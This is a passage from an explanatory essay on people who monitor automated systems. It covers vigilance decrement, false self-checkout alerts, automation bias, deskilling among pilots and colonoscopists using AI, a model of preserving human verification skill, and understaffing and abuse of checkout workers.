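The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited goes back to the Second World War. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe how the British air force asked Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth built a test in which a hand moved around a blank clock face in regular steps, and the observer had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. Over a two-hour watch, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many workplaces. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the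 Vigilance Decrement* lists closed-circuit television monitoring and airport baggage screening among them.

Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second breaks every five minutes helped considerably.

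Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong. Most of the debate uses signal detection theory, which separates two reasons why someone might report fewer targets: lower sensitivity, meaning that the person has become worse at telling targets from everything else, and a stricter criterion, meaning that the person now wants stronger evidence before reporting anything. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average strength of the evidence with and without a target, divided by the spread of that evidence. At a checkout, an attendant with lower sensitivity no longer notices that a customer's hand went past the scanner without a beep, while one with a stricter criterion notices but decides it was probably nothing.

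A stricter criterion reduces both correct reports and false alarms, whereas lower sensitivity reduces only correct reports, so false alarms can help to tell the two apart. Two teams made this comparison in 1963 and came to opposite conclusions. Klein and Feltmate describe a later analysis of many studies that found losses of sensitivity in a wide range of tasks, but Thomson and colleagues have since challenged this. They argue that modern tests are so easy that people make hardly any false alarms. The number cannot fall much further, so a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity.

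To test this, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they included some animals without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. When they compared only the responses to the two kinds of animal, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and the stricter criterion remained. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier research.

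Klein and Feltmate add a simpler possibility, that people sometimes stop looking. Someone who daydreams for a minute reports nothing, and the data then look as if both of the other explanations applied. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single cause accounts for every case, which seems right given how much the tasks differ.

How to prevent the decline depends on its cause. If people mainly stop looking, short breaks should help. If they become reluctant to report targets, this may be because they expect too many at first and adjust as they learn how rare targets are. In that case, making errors seem less rare, for instance by planting known ones as a test, might help more than breaks.

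Most of the attendants in Beck's survey worked shifts of at least two hours, which is long enough for their attention to fade. But unlike the participants in Mackworth's test, they walk around, talk to customers and answer alerts, and these interruptions reduce the vigilance decrement. Hemmerich and colleagues compare vigilance to driving on an empty motorway, and contrast it with the continuous effort of driving through a city at rush hour. An attendant may face both kinds of demand in one shift. The decrement is probably most serious in quiet shops, while in busy ones the attendant runs out of time.

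The cashier who played games on his phone when the manager was away behaved much like drivers of partly automated cars. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* notes that drivers whose vigilance has dropped tend to stop monitoring the road and do something else. Giving the cashier more machines would keep him busy clearing alerts, but this would do little to help him spot problems that do not trigger one.

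### Why most alerts can be false

Good alerts save the attendant from watching everything, but even a fairly accurate sensor can produce mostly false alerts. In another invented example, 2% of baskets contain an error, and a sensor catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the baskets without errors.

Out of 1,000 baskets, 20 contain an error and the sensor flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 correct baskets. The attendant gets 114 alerts, of which only 16, or 14%, are real:

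(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.14

Most alerts are false because correct baskets far outnumber incorrect ones. A better detection rate barely helps, since only 17% of alerts would be real even if the sensor caught every error. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% instead would raise the share of real alerts to 45%.

The 2% error rate is realistic, since University of Leicester researchers found missed scans in 1% to 4.8% of transactions. With the same sensor, about 7% of alerts would be real at an error rate of 1%, and about 29% at 4.8%. A shop with honest and careful customers therefore gets the highest share of false alerts, even if it uses the same machines as other shops.

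An attendant who gets six false alerts for every real one may reasonably start to clear alerts without looking. Most of the time this does no harm and shortens the queue. But if the attendant clears half of all alerts this way, the share of errors caught falls from 80% to 40%, although the sensor works as before.

Researchers who study how people use machines call relying on an aid too little disuse, and relying on it too much misuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. Retail TouchPoints' *How Computer Vision is Reducing Shrink and Reshaping Store Operations* says that store staff begin to ignore alerts from scales because so many are false. This is plausible, but the article promotes a competing technology and gives no figures.

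### What shops have found with scales and cameras

Weight alerts are frequent. In 2011, 82% of attendants said that customers set one off at least once an hour by not putting goods in the bag properly. Neither survey shows how many alerts were false. Beck calls this a grey area, because a customer can scan an item correctly and still set off an alert if the scale fails to recognise it.

Attendants have mixed views of the scales. In 2022, they rated weight checks among the least effective of six technologies for preventing losses, and Beck suspects false alarms were the reason. Yet at least 77% thought each of the six would be effective. In the 2011 survey, some said the scales stopped a lot of theft, while another pointed out that they do not register very light, expensive goods such as mascara.

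Several retailers have cut back on alerts. Three of the 13 in the 2018 study had turned their scales off, mainly because the interruptions frustrated customers. Others turned them off only at peak times, which reduces the queue but removes the check when attendants have the least time to watch. One retailer set its machines to ignore the first mismatch in each transaction, and said that customers were much happier and losses did not rise much.

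Turning the scales off completely looks riskier. In one case study, stores that had self-checkouts without scales lost 147% more stock than stores with no self-checkouts. The stores may have differed in other ways, so the missing scales may not explain the whole gap. Beck recommends adjusting the scales instead of abandoning them, and the example of the retailer that ignored the first mismatch gives this some support.

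Cameras can also reduce false alarms. Software compares video of the scanning area with the till's record and raises an alert if an item goes past without registering. It can also check weight alerts before they reach the attendant. In the example above, if the software rejected three-quarters of the false alerts and none of the real ones, the attendant would get about 40 alerts per 1,000 baskets instead of 114, and 40% of them would be real. It would probably reject some real alerts too.

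The number of errors a camera system finds depends as much on the system as on the customers. In the 2011 report, software and human reviewers used by an American chain found only 554 unscanned items among roughly 23 million at self-checkouts, or 0.002%, a third of the rate at staffed tills. By contrast, the 2018 report's analysis of video from €72 billion of self-checkout sales put unscanned goods at 0.44% of sales by value. The studies covered different shops, and one counted items while the other counted money, but the gap is so large that either the earlier system missed most of the errors or customers' behaviour had changed a great deal.

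The best recent evidence suggests that cameras modestly reduce losses. The University of Leicester study found that technology for identifying missed scans reduced losses by 9%, while personal display monitors, which show customers their own faces, reduced them by 12%. Attendants had rated these monitors among the least effective options in 2022, so their opinions may not be a good guide to what works. The 9% figure does not account for how many false alerts attendants had to clear.

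Showing the alert to the customer first may help more with workload. The same study found that when an on-screen message asked customers to check or rescan an item, they corrected the mistake themselves in more than 80% of cases, leaving fewer for the attendant. Customers have nothing to correct when a message is false, so either the messages were far more accurate than the invented sensor in the example above, or the 80% includes only real mistakes.

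Cameras can also miss "walkaways", in which a customer leaves with the goods after their payment fails, sometimes without realising it has failed. The trade magazine Convenience Store reports that most systems for detecting missed scans are not built to catch walkaways. Some retailers told ECR Retail Loss that these make up 20% to 30% of their self-checkout losses. Attendants seem well aware of the problem, since 90% of those in the 2022 survey thought an alert for failed payments would be effective.

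### Automation bias

An attendant who gets used to waiting for an alert is unlikely to notice a walkaway. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to miss problems it does not flag. Treating an honest customer as a thief because of a false alert is an example of the first kind of mistake, called an error of commission. If no alert sounds and the attendant overlooks a customer who is weighing shrimp as bananas, that is an error of omission.

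The most influential explanation comes from a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency (relying on an automated system) from bias (adopting its advice without checking), and attributed both to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks has to neglect something, and the task a machine seems to be handling is an obvious one to neglect, so on this view automation bias is not simply laziness. An attendant with 22 spare minutes an hour for six machines has to decide where to look, and the alerts are usually the best guide available.

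Workload does not fully explain automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists who use AI, notes that the bias also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps because the machine's output is hard to check. Studies of time pressure have produced mixed results. Fewer machines per attendant would probably help, but some of the bias could remain.

In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. People were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions if this took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. Checking a checkout alert also takes extra work, because the attendant has to cross the floor and look through somebody's shopping, whereas clearing it may take one tap.

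People can also trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which members of the public and cadets at West Point, the American military academy, made an identification, saw an AI system's advice and then decided whether to change their answer. The 1,592 members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so less often. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

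That experiment measured only errors of commission. This is common because these errors are easier to count. A researcher can record a person's first answer, show them wrong advice and see whether they abandon a correct judgement. The same method would be hard to use at a checkout, where attendants do not record a judgement of a basket before the machine raises an alert. Errors of omission are harder still to measure, because someone has to find the problems that both the machine and the person missed.

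Many of the experiments may also exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people from an online platform, where workers earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks that suited their work. Three other studies also gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias.

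Attendants fall between these groups. They know the job well, and two-thirds of those in Beck's survey had done it for more than a year. But they have little to gain from finding an unscanned item, and a queue gives them a reason to hurry.

More accurate alerts may not solve this, because they give attendants more reason to rely on them. Suppose the hypothetical sensor still catches 16 of the 20 errors in 1,000 baskets but now wrongly flags only 1% of the baskets without errors. About 62% of its alerts are then real, so the attendant has good reason to check every one. If the attendant also stops looking at the other baskets, nobody will find the remaining four errors. How much the shop loses depends on how many of those four a busy attendant was finding before.

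## How skill fades when a machine does the routine work

An attendant who waits for alerts can usually still spot an unscanned item by looking. In some other jobs, people who leave the routine work to a machine may lose the ability to do it themselves. Nobody notices the loss until the machine fails or somebody switches it off to test them, because the results don't show how well they would have done alone.

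Since Bainbridge warned of this in 1983, researchers have tested pilots in simulators and compared doctors' results before and after the arrival of AI.

### Lost skill, lost awareness and automation bias

A person who takes over from a machine may do badly because they have not been following what is going on, even if they have lost no skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) traces this distinction between practised skill and awareness of the current situation to work by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) on the "out-of-the-loop" problem. NASA slides on airline accidents make the same distinction. They list crews who lost awareness, such as that of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013, and crews whose skills had "atrophied".

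Losing track of a situation and losing a skill need different remedies. Someone can lose track within minutes and catch up by studying the instruments for a while, as Bainbridge's plant operators did when they came in early for a shift. A skill takes longer to fade, and only practice brings it back. Automation bias is a separate problem, because it can affect even a skilled and alert person.

To test for faded skill alone, a researcher has to take the machine away, tell the person that it has gone, and give them time to catch up with the situation. Real failures seldom meet any of these conditions, so accidents are a poor guide to how much skill people have lost.

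### What pilots forget

The armed forces have long worried about skills that people rarely use. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real, and that automation creates the same problem for manual skills.

A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer suggested that some flying skills last much longer than others. The researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months, then retested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at the mental side of flying, such as remembering procedures and picturing where the aircraft was.

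Airline pilots still fly regularly, but the autopilot and navigation computer do much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether pilots' manual flying skills fade as a result. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

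The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well. All 16 had practised flying by hand without aids during their early training, but only two still did so at least sometimes. When arriving at the airport on autopilot, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 8% of cases and more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 2%. When they flew by hand with only the basic instruments, these figures were 15% and 10%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Casner and colleagues describe the pilots as rusty rather than incapable. But with only 16 pilots, the study could easily have missed a real decline.

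The pilots did worse at navigation. They had to find their way with radio beacons instead of the navigation computer, which all of them had trained to do but none had practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. Their mistakes came later, when they had to keep track of their position and work out what to do next. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must give up the landing if the runway is not in sight. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, and only one of the 16 pilots made no errors.

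The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally warns of instrument faults, then created three such faults. Nearly every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, but many did not work out what it was in time. When one altimeter began to lag, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters were correct. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

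Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots can keep their thinking skills by following what the computer does, and lose them if their attention drifts. This is plausible, but with only 16 pilots, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The pilots who daydreamed more may also have been worse navigators to begin with.

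A larger problem is that Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once. They had no scores from before the pilots began using automation and no comparison group who had never used it, so the study cannot measure how much skill the pilots have lost. It shows that experienced pilots are now bad at certain tasks, and their accounts of their training suggest that they were once better. Navigating by beacon may also just be harder than holding a speed.

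Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also linked recent practice to skill at flying by hand, in simulator tests of airline pilots. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) studied 126 randomly selected airline pilots flying a precision approach by hand. Gan and Gan report that, in this study, recent practice predicted performance better than either total flying experience or time since flight school. A pilot with decades of experience may therefore fly less accurately by hand than a junior colleague who has practised more recently.

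Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that automation erodes fine motor skills, while Casner and colleagues found that hand-flying lasts. The results probably differ because the studies measured different amounts of decline. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while a precision approach can reveal much smaller ones. Both results are consistent with hand-flying becoming less exact without practice but seldom failing outright. However, neither Ebbatson's study nor Haslbeck's assigned pilots to practise more or less, so pilots who often fly by hand may differ in other ways, such as enjoying it more.

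### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can now analyse the video as the doctor works and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

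Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the AI was switched on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed all of them, and each had done more than 2,000 before the study.

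The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the rate had stayed the same, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. A hospital that used AI for every patient could not have seen such a change.

Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes between the two periods could also explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, and they may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The doctors may also have been busier.

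The results with AI give another reason to suspect that a difference in patients explains the fall in the unaided detection rate. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, less than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues think that deskilling may have lowered the unaided rate and so made AI look more useful in earlier trials than it was. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates would have fallen both with and without AI.

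The drop was also much larger among the five women in the group, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. The women account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. Their starting rate was unusually high, and unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nothing has changed.

Some criticisms of the study are weaker than they look. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that two other measures did not fall significantly, which they consider hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, as did the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level, but these are so rare that the study could not have ruled out a fall of the same size.

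Even if the AI did cause the drop, lost practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors had been qualified for an average of nearly 28 years, and they still performed at least 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, only 18% fewer than before. That reduction seems too small to have worn away so much skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI help. If habits of looking are the cause, doctors might recover as soon as they paid closer attention. Data on how long the doctors spent examining each bowel might have helped to settle this, but the researchers had none.

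### The follow-up studies

The strongest evidence on whether doctors recover their skills comes from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma.

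| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors did colonoscopies without AI, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm might therefore be temporary.

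But the Norwegian result does not rule out deskilling. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order over many months, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, especially among the less experienced. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

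A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection, and the doctors who had been best at finding adenomas kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". Okumura's team was more careful in its *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), accepting that the study could not easily separate the effects of AI from other differences. The doctors in the study, like those in Poland, used AI for some patients and not for others. Their unaided results did not get worse, so alternating between working with and without AI cannot be enough on its own to cause a decline.

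Budzyń and two co-authors now describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and have called for trials to test whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills after using AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), which also covers the Norwegian trial, calls the findings inconsistent. The colonoscopy research gives reason to check for deskilling wherever doctors use AI, but it does not show that deskilling usually happens.

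### Learning with AI help

The Polish doctors had learned their trade long before they had AI, so their results cannot show how it affects beginners.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment on people learning to use a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. According to Gan and Gan, it showed that AI help can affect how much people learn, depending on how they use it. This matters for employers who expect today's junior programmers to review AI-written code later. But the participants were learning something new, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly experienced programmers lose their skills.

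In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found many more polyps while they had AI, but after they lost it their results were not significantly better than at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients. The AI seems to have improved their work without teaching them much. Okumura's team cites a more encouraging study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025), in which using AI during initial training improved trainees' later colonoscopies. So beginners do not always learn less with AI, and how they use it may matter more than whether they have it.

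### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Skill may also fade because an organisation decides it is no longer worth paying for. Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a mathematical model of that decision. In their model, the organisation needs to preserve "verification capacity", which is its people's ability to detect a given kind of error without their usual automated checker.

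The model uses d′, the measure of sensitivity from vigilance research, for how well reviewers can tell errors from correct work. Gan and Gan assume that the evidence from different sources adds up as follows:

d′² = B + K + G

Here B is what an untrained person could notice, K is what human skill adds, and G is what the automated checker adds. When the checker fails, G drops to zero. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of correct work, the share of errors they detect is:

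detection rate = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

The function Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given value, and 1.645 is the threshold that keeps false alarms at 5%.

Extra human skill is worth less when the checker is good, because fewer errors are left to catch. In Gan and Gan's illustration, where B is 0.25, raising human skill from 1 to 2 increases detection from about 59% to 68% with a weak checker (G = 2.25), but only from 99.4% to 99.6% with a strong one (G = 16). Training costs the same in both cases, so an organisation with the strong checker has much less reason to pay for it.

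The organisation in the model takes into account that skill would still be valuable when the checker failed. It knows that it loses 15% of its skill each period without practice or training, and that the checker is out of action 20% of the time on average. It also bears the full cost of every missed error. It chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total costs. The table gives the results for three checkers after a long period without a failure.

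| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

All these figures come from the model. Gan and Gan chose its inputs to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from any real organisation.

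With the strong checker, the organisation detects nearly every error while the checker works, but only about one in five once it fails. People with no training would detect about one in eight. The organisation foresees this loss of skill and accepts it, because keeping everyone in practice would cost more than the errors it prevented. Skill therefore fades even though nobody in the model is careless or complacent. An organisation that bears only part of the harm from its errors would keep even less skill. With the medium checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

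The result depends on the checker replacing human skill. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, for instance by producing evidence that only an expert can interpret. Improving such a tool could give an organisation more reason to train people. Even in the model, skill and a weak checker can reinforce each other if reviewers are allowed very few false alarms. Gan and Gan also leave out automation bias, so a real reviewer might do worse than in the model while the checker is working.

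### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation might plan to retrain people once the checker fails, but training takes time. In a separate example, Gan and Gan suppose that an organisation needs a skill level of 1 to detect enough errors, that it loses 10% of its skill each period, and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. If it starts with exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training helps. To still have 1 in the last of those periods, it must start with:

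1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

On the day the checker fails, the organisation therefore needs about 37% more skill than the job requires. If a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods, it needs to start with 1/q^(L − 1) times the required level. With a loss of 15% per period instead of 10%, it would need to start with 1.63 times the required level.

The organisation would need less if it already had trainees about to qualify, or if checking by hand during the failure kept people in practice. The second seems likely in many jobs, since people would be doing the work they had stopped practising. The calculation still shows what an organisation would have to measure before relying on people as a backup: how much skill they have now, how fast they lose it and how long training takes. None of the pilot or colonoscopy studies measured all three.

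### Does fading matter if the machine rarely fails?

If a machine works nearly all the time, losing the skill to do its work may be acceptable. Gan and Gan's figures partly support this. Over a long run that includes both working and failed periods, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker.

The advantage would be greater if failures were rarer. If the checkers were out of action only 1% of the time, and people's skills were those in the table, the organisation with the strong checker would miss about 1.5% of errors, compared with 13.3% for the other. If every missed error does the same modest amount of harm, it would be foolish to give up the better checker to keep people in practice.

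But more than half of the errors that the first organisation missed would fall within that 1% of the time. This matters if a single error can be disastrous, or if errors become more common when the checker is down. A software update might break the checker and introduce new faults at the same time, and an attacker could wait for a failure before acting. A low average rate of missed errors then offers little protection, and the organisation may need to guarantee a minimum detection rate whenever the checker fails. In the illustration, guaranteeing a rate of at least 50% would add about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the strong checker and nothing to the costs of the others.

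Besides keeping people in practice, an organisation could prepare for a failure by having a second checker or by stopping work until the first one is running again. A shop can close a faulty self-checkout and send customers to a cashier, and a hospital can often postpone a colonoscopy, but the crew of an aircraft with no reliable airspeed reading has to keep flying. An organisation could also tell reviewers to flag anything doubtful. In the model, letting them wrongly flag 20% of correct work instead of 5% raises detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6% with no extra training.

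The argument also assumes that the machine does better than people did before, and that somebody will notice if it stops doing so. The Polish study does not show that patients benefited, because doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced. One expert, whose reaction the Science Media Centre published, summed up a possible response to the study as "who cares if more cancer is identified", but also noted that an AI left unsupervised could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. People who have lost the skill to do the work may be unable to tell when this is happening.

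Another defence of letting skills fade is that some are obsolete. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, describe "skill reallocation", in which a doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps could pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist, similarly told Scientific American that people should think about "which skills people want to maintain and which they're willing to outsource".

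That choice is harder than it sounds, because people may need a skill to check the machine long after they have stopped needing it to do the job. The pilots in Casner's simulator could still tune a radio beacon, a skill that may be obsolete for a pilot with a navigation computer. But they struggled to work out where the aircraft was and what should happen next, and a pilot needs to know both to notice that the computer is wrong.

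## Blame, abuse and lack of authority in monitoring jobs

People may have to answer for a machine's mistakes even if they have lost the skill to check it, or have the skill but lack the time, information or power to use it.

A self-checkout attendant usually arrives after the machine has stopped, and has to find out why while the customer waits. Checking a bag for unpaid goods implies that the customer may have stolen something, however tactfully the attendant does it, so some cashiers resort to scapegoating or hyperservicing. When most alerts are false, most of the customers under suspicion have done nothing wrong, and attendants report that some of these customers become abusive.

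Attendants do not set the sensitivity of the scale or decide how many machines they watch, but a manager may still hold them responsible for thefts. *“All too human” or the emergence of a techno-induced feeling* (2022) is based on interviews with 13 cashiers at a European supermarket chain. One of them, Stéphanie, said her manager disliked her doing anything else, such as putting bags away, when she should have been watching for theft. When Stéphanie objected that two eyes were not enough for four machines, the manager treated her complaint about staffing as a fault in her and told her she needed glasses. The manager may have thought the workload reasonable, since four machines is fewer than the five or six that retailers recommended to ECR Retail Loss.

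### The Shift Project survey

*Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, by Eom and Schneider, is one of the first studies to link self-checkout with staffing and abuse. It comes from the Shift Project, an American research group that surveys hourly workers at large shops and restaurants. The study used answers from 14,778 workers who were asked how often there were too few staff to get all the work done. In stores with self-checkout, 29% said "always" and 61% said "always" or "often", compared with 23% and 52% in stores without it.

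Differences between companies were much larger. Only 3% of workers at the grocery chain Trader Joe's said their store was always understaffed, compared with 37% at Safeway, 45% at Target and 47% at the pharmacy chain CVS.

Eom and Schneider adjusted the comparison between stores with and without self-checkout for workers' gender, ethnicity, age, education and marital status. They also adjusted for union coverage, manager status, time in the job, pay, sick leave and advance notice of shifts. The gap is therefore unlikely to arise just because stores with self-checkout employ younger people or pay less.

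However, the adjustments they list do not include the company or the type of shop. In the wider survey, 58% of grocery workers said their store had self-checkout, compared with 5% of those in clothes shops. If supermarkets are short of staff for other reasons, some of the gap in understaffing would appear even if the machines had no effect. A company that keeps staffing to a minimum may also be keener to install self-checkouts, and a shop that cannot find enough cashiers may install them for that reason. The Shift Project surveys a new set of workers each time, so Eom and Schneider could not follow the same stores to see whether understaffing got worse after the machines arrived.

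The sample was not random either. The Shift Project recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and offered them a chance to win a $500 gift card. People with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. When Eom and Schneider weighted the answers to match the demographics of American service workers and the mix of industries in each state, the results changed little. Weighting cannot correct for this grievance bias, but the bias would produce the gap only if it were stronger among workers from stores with self-checkout than among those from other stores.

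Understaffing was much more strongly linked to how customers behaved. In stores that were always understaffed, 26% of workers said customers never or rarely treated them with respect, compared with 12% elsewhere. In the same stores, 25% said customers often or always bullied them, for instance by humiliating or constantly criticising them, compared with 11% elsewhere. Eom and Schneider adjusted these figures in a similar way.

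Understaffing could easily cause some of this, since customers who wait longer are more likely to lose their temper. But rude customers may also drive employees to quit, which leaves the store short of staff. Each respondent also answered both questions, so someone unhappy at work might have given negative answers to both.

Eom and Schneider also found that workers in stores with self-checkout were 14% more likely than those in stores without it to say that customers rarely or never respected them, and 12% more likely to report frequent bullying by customers. These are relative increases, so a 14% rise from 15%, for example, would bring the share of workers only to about 17%.

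Eom and Schneider conclude that self-checkout often leads to understaffing, which leads to more disrespect and bullying. Even if both links are causal, their figures suggest that understaffing explains only part of the increase. The share of workers reporting constant understaffing was 6 percentage points higher in stores with self-checkout, and workers who reported it were 14 points more likely to report disrespect. Multiplying the two gives an increase in disrespect of about 0.8 points, or 6% of the starting rate, which is less than half of the 14% increase they found. The same calculation for bullying also gives about 6%, half of the 12% increase they found.

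This calculation is rough because it combines results from different rounds of the survey and leaves out stores that were often but not always understaffed. The rest of the link could come from faulty machines, customers who resent being suspected of theft, or differences between types of shop. The survey also covered all store staff, including those who never work near the tills, so any effect on attendants could be larger than these averages.

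### Cashiers who felt inferior to the machine

Customers thought less of the cashiers at Stéphanie's supermarket chain, called "BigGrocery" in the study, and some cashiers had begun to think less of themselves too. The cashiers alternated from day to day between a staffed till and the self-checkout area, and many had begun to compare themselves with the machines instead of with colleagues. Eight of the 13 described the machine as the new ideal worker, because it never lost focus or made a mistake.

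Simon, a cashier, said he still thought someone could make a €2 error once a month and be good at the job. But "the error of the self-checkout is like zero", he said, and by that standard he was a bad cashier. Clémence had become faster since the early 1990s and no longer made mistakes with money, yet she felt she was working poorly. Sabrina remembered a colleague who knew customers' names and habits and whom people had considered the perfect cashier. She thought that colleague would almost be "the weak link" today.

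The comparison is unfair to the cashiers. A self-checkout may count money perfectly, but customers do the scanning, and they miss enough items to put the true error rate well above zero. Simon had noticed the double standard. He said customers were patient when they made a mistake at the machine but huffed when he took a couple of seconds to cancel an item he had scanned twice.

The interviews lasted nearly two hours on average, and the interviewer had worked as a supermarket cashier, which probably helped people speak freely. But the researchers asked directly about the ideal worker and about the cashiers' sense of their own value, so the questions may have encouraged the comparison with machines. The study also relied on people's memories of what the job used to be like. The more senior cashiers seemed to take the change hardest, while newer ones were often more pragmatic. The study covered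 only thirteen people at one chain, so it cannot show how common these feelings are.

If they are common, they could affect how well people monitor machines. An attendant who believes the machine is the better worker may be slower to overrule it, which would add to automation bias. The researchers did not test this.

### The moral crumple zone

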